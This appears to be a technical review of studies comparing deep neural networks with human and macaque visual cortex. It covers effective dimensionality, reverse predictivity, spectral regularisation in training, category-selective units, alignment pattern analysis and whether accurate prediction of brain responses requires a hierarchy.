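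To test which kind of dimensions the sharing depends on, Shen and colleagues also compressed either the network's positions or its features, using 5,000 images. Compressing positions greatly reduced sharing with V1 to V4 but hardly affected sharing with later ventral regions. Compressing features had a much smaller effect in V1 to V4 and a large one in the later regions. Nakamura and colleagues averaged over position and studied only V1 to hV4, so they probably removed many of the dimensions their networks shared with those regions. However, Shen and colleagues report this evidence for only one network, and only in a short conference paper.

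### Do networks with more dimensions predict better?

A simpler explanation for good predictions is that the network has many dimensions, whatever they are. Elmoznino and Bonner proposed a version of this in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*. They found that networks with higher effective dimensionality, measured as the participation ratio of the network's eigenvalues, tended to predict visual cortex better. This is plausible up to a point, because a network with fewer dimensions than the brain's response can't account for all of that response, as Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) point out in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*. But having enough dimensions doesn't guarantee a perfect prediction. For example, adding units that respond at random to each image would raise effective dimensionality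 without improving the predictions.

Canatar and colleagues found no strong correlation between effective dimensionality and prediction error in any of the four regions in their macaque data. Their theory can explain this, because the error depends on how the eigenvectors line up with the brain as well as on the eigenvalues. The result isn't a straightforward failure to replicate, though, because they used full activations, whereas Elmoznino and Bonner had first pooled the activations over position or reduced them with principal component analysis. Whether effective dimensionality is a useful guide may depend on how the activations are prepared.

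Results from outside vision also count against dimensionality as a general explanation. Tuckute and colleagues found that the effective dimensionality of audio networks correlated with how well they predicted brain responses, but didn't explain the differences between networks. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) describes a more direct test. The researchers passed the language that people had heard in the scanner through random mathematical functions to get untrained features with as many dimensions as they wanted. Prediction improved as they added dimensions, but levelled off at a correlation of about 0.04 beyond roughly 150 dimensions. The best layers of trained language and speech models exceeded 0.1 with fewer dimensions.

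In vision, training tends to increase both the number of dimensions and their match to the brain. Chen and Bonner extracted only 9,413 dimensions from 20 untrained ResNet-18s, compared with 36,596 from 20 trained ones. Any comparison that includes both trained and untrained networks will therefore tend to show a link between dimensionality and prediction, even if only the better match improves prediction. The swap by Canatar and colleagues separates the two effects, and its results in IT favour the better match as the explanation.

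### How shared dimensions could produce ties

If trained networks share a small set of strong dimensions, and accuracy depends mostly on strong dimensions, many trained networks should be about equally accurate. Two networks could share the eight dimensions that account for nearly all their accuracy and still differ completely in hundreds of weaker ones. Their recovery profiles would probably look alike too, because the target reference gives almost all its weight to a handful of dimensions. This would fit the small profile differences among the trained networks that Nakamura and colleagues tested, although nobody has checked whether the universal dimensions are the ones that recover the target reference.

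This wouldn't show whether either network has the brain's full set of dimensions. Ten universal dimensions can't reproduce all of the more than one hundred that people share with one another, even if they score well on RSA. But the networks may still have the rest, since Shen and colleagues found that a single ResNet-50 shares thousands of dimensions with visual cortex.

The explanation is less convincing when a trained network and its untrained copy predict equally well. The dimensions that untrained networks share are less like the brain's, so the two are more likely to be using different dimensions.

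Researchers could test the explanation by taking trained networks with equal prediction accuracy and removing the dimensions they share. If the shared dimensions caused the equal accuracy, each network's remaining dimensions should predict much less, and the networks might no longer be equally accurate. Researchers could also run cross-decomposition between each network and the same person's brain, using all 10,000 images. If the curves stayed together at every rank, the networks would share about as much with the brain at every level of detail. If the curves separated after the first ten or so dimensions, one network would have more in common with that person's visual cortex than the other, despite their equal accuracy.

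## Testing the match in reverse and across brain regions

Researchers build a recovery profile from the target brain's dimensions, so it omits dimensions that only the network has. It also covers only one region at a time. Two networks could have equal prediction accuracy and the same profile in V1, yet differ in how many extra dimensions they contain or how they relate to the rest of visual cortex. Researchers can detect extra dimensions by reversing the regression to predict the network from the brain. To check the relation to other regions, they can take a network layer that matches one region and score it against the others.

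### Predicting the network from the brain

In forward prediction, the usual direction, a regression predicts each neuron or voxel from the network's units. In reverse prediction, it predicts each unit from the neurons. Researchers average the variance explained over neurons in the forward direction and over units in the reverse.

The two averages can be far apart. Suppose a network layer has four independent dimensions with equal variance, and the neurons in a brain region carry only two of them. The network can predict every neuron perfectly, so the forward score is 100%. The neurons carry no information about the other two dimensions, so the reverse score is 50%. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* points out that measures such as RSA and CKA are symmetric. Extra dimensions can lower an RSA score, but the score doesn't show which system has them.

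Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, compared networks with recordings from macaque IT in both directions. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), which announced the journal version, they used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, including faces, cars, chairs and zebras, against natural, indoor or outdoor backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the same objects in other styles, such as outlines and drawings. A conference version, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), describes recordings from 288 sites in two macaques.

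Networks with high forward scores explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses, but often contained units that the neurons couldn't predict. When Muzellec and Kar predicted one monkey's neurons from the other's, they got similar scores in both directions. The imbalance between networks and neurons appeared in several architectures, including AlexNet and a vision transformer.

They call units that the neurons predict well "common" and units that the neurons predict badly "unique". The common units were also more closely related to behaviour. In the conference version, 80 people and the macaques had to tell pairs of objects apart, and some images were reliably harder than others. The tenth of units that the neurons predicted best were better at predicting both species' performance than the tenth they predicted worst. Similarly, the neurons that the other monkey's neurons predicted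 best were better at predicting human behaviour.

This makes it less likely that the common units are a by-product of the regression. But part of the link could come from units that hardly respond to any of these ten objects, since they would be both hard to predict from neurons and useless for telling the objects apart. Comparing common and unique units that vary equally across the images would rule this out.

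Common units resemble the universal dimensions of Mahner and colleagues, which also predicted macaque IT and human choices better than the rest of each network did. But Mahner and colleagues looked for dimensions that recur in other networks, while Muzellec and Kar looked for units that brain activity can predict. A unit could recur in every network and still be unique in Muzellec and Kar's sense if all the networks had learned something that IT doesn't represent.

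The reverse score matters most when two networks recover the same dimensions of the target. The network with the lower reverse score probably has more dimensions that the brain lacks. Someone who only wants to predict brain responses can ignore these extra dimensions, since the regression gives them little weight. They are a bigger problem for anyone who treats the network as a hypothesis about how the brain recognises objects, which is Kar's concern in the York University announcement.

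### Could too few neurons create the gap?

A network layer can have tens of thousands of units, and researchers can read out all of them without noise. In IT, they record from a few hundred sites. Some of the network's dimensions may therefore seem missing from the brain only because no electrode was near the neurons that carry them.

In the example above, suppose the recorded neurons carry only one of the region's two dimensions. The network still predicts them perfectly, so the forward score stays at 100%, but the reverse score falls from 50% to 25% even though neither the network nor the brain has changed.

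Muzellec and Kar answer this kind of objection by comparing monkeys with each other. The imbalance disappears when neural recordings are both source and target, so they conclude that the networks really do represent images differently. The comparison does show that recordings from one brain can predict those from another. But we would expect two similar samples of neurons from the same region to predict each other equally well, even if both samples were too small. If the electrodes in both monkeys picked up the same single dimension, each monkey's recordings would predict the other's perfectly, and we would not notice the dimension that both samples missed.

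A more direct control would be to pick a few hundred units from one network, add noise to match the recordings, and use them to predict all the units of another network. If this small sample predicted the second network well, a shortage of neurons would be a less likely reason for the low reverse scores. The paper's software, *reverse pred*, already includes a function for predicting one model from another. Researchers can also check whether the reverse score levels off as they add neurons, as Feather and colleagues recommend for the consistency between brains.

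Muzellec and Kar report that the number of dimensions in a network's features influences its reverse score. This is partly intended, since a network with many dimensions that IT lacks should score badly. The influence is a flaw only if IT has those dimensions too and the recordings miss them. We can't rule that out, because Gauthaman and colleagues found signal along thousands of dimensions in human visual cortex, many more than a few hundred recording sites could separate.

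How a network is trained also affects the gap. In a talk, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, Muzellec said larger networks and networks optimised for a single task had higher forward scores but lower reverse scores. Training on several behaviourally meaningful objectives could improve both. The shortage of neurons was the same for every network, so it can't by itself explain why some networks do better than others in both directions. It could still lower all the reverse scores, especially for the networks with the most dimensions.

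Thobani and colleagues also recommend using the inter-animal transform class to map in both directions, because a mapping that works from network to brain may have no inverse. A network passes only if it could stand in for a typical animal as both the source and the target of the mapping.

### Changing a network to make it more predictable

Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to reduce the imbalance by changing how a network learns. They measured success with a formula from Muzellec and Kar that combines the forward score F and the reverse score R:

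combined score = 2FR / (F + R)

This is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two scores, so a high forward score can't make up for a very low reverse score. If F is 0.5 and R is 0.1, the combined score is 0.1/0.6 = 0.17, whereas the ordinary average is 0.30.

The researchers trained versions of ResNet-50 with SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph. They wanted to control the spectrum of one late layer, which is the rate at which variance falls from one principal component to the next. They described it with a power law, in which the variance of component i is proportional to i^−α, so a larger α means a steeper fall. During training, they penalised the network whenever the layer's α differed from a chosen value.

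Kostousov and colleagues trained the networks without brain data, then tested them against responses to 3,200 images at 168 recording sites in macaque IT. Averaging the responses to 50 showings of each image kept noise low. The networks with the steepest spectra had a reverse score of 29%, compared with 12% for the ordinary network. The combined score rose from about 20% to 31%, a relative gain of 55%.

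The change in training probably reduced forward accuracy by at least nine percentage points, and perhaps by more than 25, although Kostousov and colleagues call the loss modest. Their combined score of 31% and reverse score of 29% imply a forward score of about 33% for the network with the modified training. The same calculation gives about 60% for the ordinary network. That second figure is uncertain, because small rounding errors in the published scores change it a lot, but it is unlikely to be below 44%.

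A steeper spectrum concentrates a layer's activity in fewer dimensions, which makes its units easier to predict from any source that has those dimensions. The reverse score can therefore rise just because the network has lost some dimensions that the neurons don't share, even if it has learned nothing new about what the brain represents. The fall in forward accuracy suggests that it lost some useful dimensions as well. We could test this explanation of the reverse score by predicting the units from another network before and after the change. If that score rose as much as the score from neurons, the units would simply have become easier to predict.

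The results also don't support simply copying the brain's spectrum. Earlier researchers had reported an α of about 1 for visual cortex, but the combined score kept improving beyond that value. Forward accuracy depended more on the strength of the penalty than on the α it produced, so the penalty must have changed something besides α. Canatar and colleagues had found that forward prediction of IT depends mainly on the directions of a network's dimensions, and retraining can change those directions as well as the variances along them.

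The improvement was largest in the common units, which Kostousov and colleagues define as the 20% of units with the highest reverse scores. Among these, the forward and reverse scores were about equal at intermediate values of α. With the steepest spectra, the reverse score reached 45% and the forward score fell to 37%, the opposite of the usual imbalance. The study covers one architecture, one layer and one set of recordings, so it shows that training can change the imbalance but doesn't establish a general way to build a more brain-like network.

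### Removing the units that look most like the region

Some regions of human visual cortex respond most strongly to one category of image: the fusiform face area (FFA) to faces, the extrastriate body area (EBA) to bodies, and the parahippocampal place area (PPA) to scenes. Trained networks also contain units that respond most strongly to one of these categories, but these units may not be counterparts of the brain regions.

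In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) tested that assumption with human fMRI data from the Natural Scenes Dataset. They identified selective units in 35 pretrained networks using the same images that had located the selective regions in people's brains. A face-selective unit, for example, had to respond more strongly to faces than to each of the other categories, by a strict statistical threshold. None of 20 untrained networks had units that met the threshold for all three categories.

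They first compared responses to the 515 shared photographs. For each photograph, they averaged the responses of a region's selective voxels and, separately, those of a network's selective units, then correlated the two sets of averages. They also ran RSA on the full response patterns. Both comparisons include a noise correction, which can push a correlation slightly above 1.

| Region | Average response: agreement between people | Average response: best network's shortfall | RSA: agreement between people | RSA: best network's shortfall |
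|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFA | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| EBA | 0.99 | 0.25 | 1.09 | 0.62 |
| PPA | 1.01 | 0.31 | 1.02 | 0.75 |

The match between people is almost perfect, and even the best network falls well short of it. In many cases, a brain region was more similar to a different category-selective region than to the network's matching selective units. A gap also remained when Dipani and Ratan Murty ignored category and chose the unit that best matched each voxel.

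They then tested whether the selective units matter for prediction. For each region, they fitted ridge regressions to 485 photographs and tested them on the 515 shared ones, using data from four people. One regression used every unit in a layer, another left out the selective units, and a third used only those units. Leaving out the selective units had little effect on accuracy, so they weren't necessary for predicting the region. They weren't sufficient either, since using only them reduced accuracy substantially.

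Within a single network, the full layer and the layer without its face-selective units predict the FFA about equally well, even though researchers would be most likely to call those units the network's face area. The prediction must come largely from combinations of other units.

The removal test is evidence against a special role for individual face-selective units, but it doesn't show that the network can predict the FFA without information about faces. Units just below the selectivity threshold may still respond more to faces than to most other things, and a regression can combine many such units. Other units can also carry the same information as the ones removed.

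Dipani and Ratan Murty also found some of the images responsible for the mismatch. They formed their hypotheses using one person and one network, then tested them on seven other people, ten other networks and new photographs. Face-selective units showed a larger difference between their responses to human and animal faces than the FFA did. Whether limbs were visible affected body-selective units more than the EBA. People in a scene reduced the PPA's response much more than that of scene-selective units.

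A recovery profile wouldn't provide this information, because its dimensions have no names. It could still help with the removal test if researchers computed a profile for the FFA with and without the face-selective units. If the profile dropped while accuracy held steady, those units would supply a reproducible dimension that barely affects the accuracy score. If both stayed the same, the rest of the layer could fully replace those units, at least for the dimensions in the target reference.

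### Comparing one layer with many regions

A layer that predicts V1 well may predict V4 and the FFA just as well. In that case, its V1 score is weak evidence that it resembles V1 in particular. Höfling and colleagues developed alignment pattern analysis to detect this problem, using their fMRI data from ten people watching short videos.

The analysis begins with people. The researchers take one person's V1 as the source and compare it with each of 19 visual regions in another person. This gives a list of 19 scores, the alignment pattern of V1:

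pattern = [score with V1, score with V2, …, score with region 19]

They divide each score by the pairwise human reference for the region being compared, so that noise alone doesn't make a region look unrelated to V1. They repeat this for every region and every pair of people. To get a network's pattern for V1, they choose the layer that best matches V1 on the training videos, then score that layer against all 19 regions. They measure the similarity of two patterns as the Pearson correlation between their lists of scores.

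Here is an invented example with four regions and two networks that tie in V1:

| Source | V1 | V2 | V4 | Fusiform face complex | Correlation with the human pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Network A | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Network B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Network A's match weakens in later regions, as a person's does. Network B's layer matches all four regions about equally, so it seems to represent something common to all of visual cortex. Network B would also have the higher average over the four regions, so it would rank above Network A on a leaderboard that used that average.

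The test needs a stable human pattern for comparison. For each person, Höfling and colleagues averaged the patterns of all pairs that didn't include that person, then correlated this average with the patterns that had the person as the target. Each region's pattern was highly consistent between people and differed from those of other regions. In six regions, including V1, V2 and V3, the patterns also resembled the density of nerve fibres between regions more than expected by chance. The fibre densities were estimated from brain scans of 1,065 other people.

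The networks did much worse on this test. Höfling and colleagues mainly used RSA here, because regression scores had already reached the human reference in almost every region. Networks that tied in one region often had quite different patterns across the others, and no network's pattern was as close to the human patterns as those were to each other. The V-JEPA 2 video models, which had the highest scores overall, did badly on this test for most regions. For most regions, few networks were level with the best on both their score in the region and their pattern.

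Noise in the human data probably doesn't explain the networks' shortfall, because a noisy source should disadvantage the brains rather than the networks.

How networks store information may be a better explanation. In many modern networks, each layer adds to the output of the one before instead of replacing it, so a late layer can retain much of what an early layer computed. Such a layer could match several regions at once even if the network processes images in a brain-like order. Höfling and colleagues would still count this as a difference from the brain, and they would be right to do so for a claim about V1 specifically. But the difference may reflect where a network keeps its information more than which information it has.

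Pattern similarity also isn't enough by itself. Correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores, so in the example, network A has a correlation of 1.00 even though it matches each region only half as well as a person does. A network with scores a tenth as high could have the same correlation. The researchers therefore also require a good score in the region.

A recovery profile shows which of V1's reproducible dimensions a layer recovers, while an alignment pattern shows whether the layer's match is specific to V1. Because Nakamura and colleagues joined several layers of each network into one list of features, their profiles can't show which layer resembles which region. They could combine the two methods by matching a layer to V1 and then computing its recovery profile in all seven of their regions. Profiles computed the same way from another person's V1 would provide the human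 reference. If the layer recovered more of hV4 than that person's V1 did, its features would be less specific to V1 than the brain's.

### Accurate prediction without a hierarchy

Researchers often describe V1 to V4 as a hierarchy, in which each area builds on the one before. The layers of trained networks, such as the DINOv3 models of Raugel and colleagues, tend to match the areas in the same order. This could mean that a network needs a hierarchy to predict these areas accurately.

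St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, tested this with human fMRI from the Natural Scenes Dataset. They trained networks from scratch to predict brain responses, instead of training them on a visual task and fitting a regression afterwards. One network used a single branch to predict V1, V2, V3 and V4 together, while the other had four separate branches, each trained on one area. Each voxel's prediction could draw on all layers of its branch, so both designs could develop a hierarchy if that improved prediction.

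The single-branch network predicted responses to new photographs better than AlexNet did in 80% of voxels, averaged over the eight people. It also predicted responses to artificial images, such as gratings and noise, better than AlexNet did. On these images, the two brain-trained networks nearly tied in V1 to V3, and the four-branch network was more accurate in 68% of V4 voxels. The four-branch network has more adjustable weights, but neither design had a clear advantage when the researchers equalised their capacity.

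To find out whether the networks had learned a hierarchy, St-Yves and colleagues distinguished three meanings of the word:

| Type | Meaning | Single branch | Four branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | Later areas combine information from larger parts of the image | Yes | Yes |
| Compositional | Later areas need more processing steps | Yes | No |
| Entailment | The features for a later area include those for earlier ones | Yes | No |

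For the compositional type, they measured how much accuracy depended on the lower half of the layers. In AlexNet and the single-branch network, the lower half's unique contribution fell from about 60% in V1 to about 30% in V4. In the four-branch network, it was about 75% in V1 to V3 and over 90% in V4, so V4 didn't require deeper processing than V1.

For the entailment test, the researchers froze the features a network had learned for one area and fitted only a new final stage to predict another area. In a strict hierarchy, features learned for V4 should also predict V1, because V4 depends on what V1 computes, but features learned for V1 should fail to predict V4. The researchers summarised the results as an index that is 1 for strict entailment and 0 for none. The index was 1.0 for AlexNet, 0.9 for the single-branch network and 0.3 for the four-branch network.

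St-Yves and colleagues ran the same test on measured brain responses instead of the networks' outputs, and the index was 0.0. This does not prove that the brain has no such hierarchy, because the frozen features came from the four-branch network, which makes a resemblance to that network likely from the start. The researchers also warn that noise in the brain data makes the result hard to interpret.

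A recovery profile would probably not distinguish these two networks. Their predictions for the same voxels correlated highly, more than either network's did with AlexNet's, so they must predict nearly the same response patterns. The transfer test distinguishes them because, like alignment pattern analysis, it uses features matched to one area to predict the others. Features matched to V4 predict V1 with little loss of accuracy in the single-branch network, but not in the four-branch network.

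The tie is limited evidence about hierarchy. Depending on the person and area, the brain-trained networks explained between 37% and 78% of the explainable variance, so a hierarchy might still be necessary to explain some of the rest. The study also covers no areas beyond V4, and recognising objects may need more steps than predicting responses in these four areas.

Accurate prediction by a network without a hierarchy also doesn't show that the brain works without one. St-Yves and colleagues point out that deleting the V1 branch of the four-branch network would not affect its predictions for V2 to V4. In the brain, inactivating V1 greatly reduces activity in all three areas.
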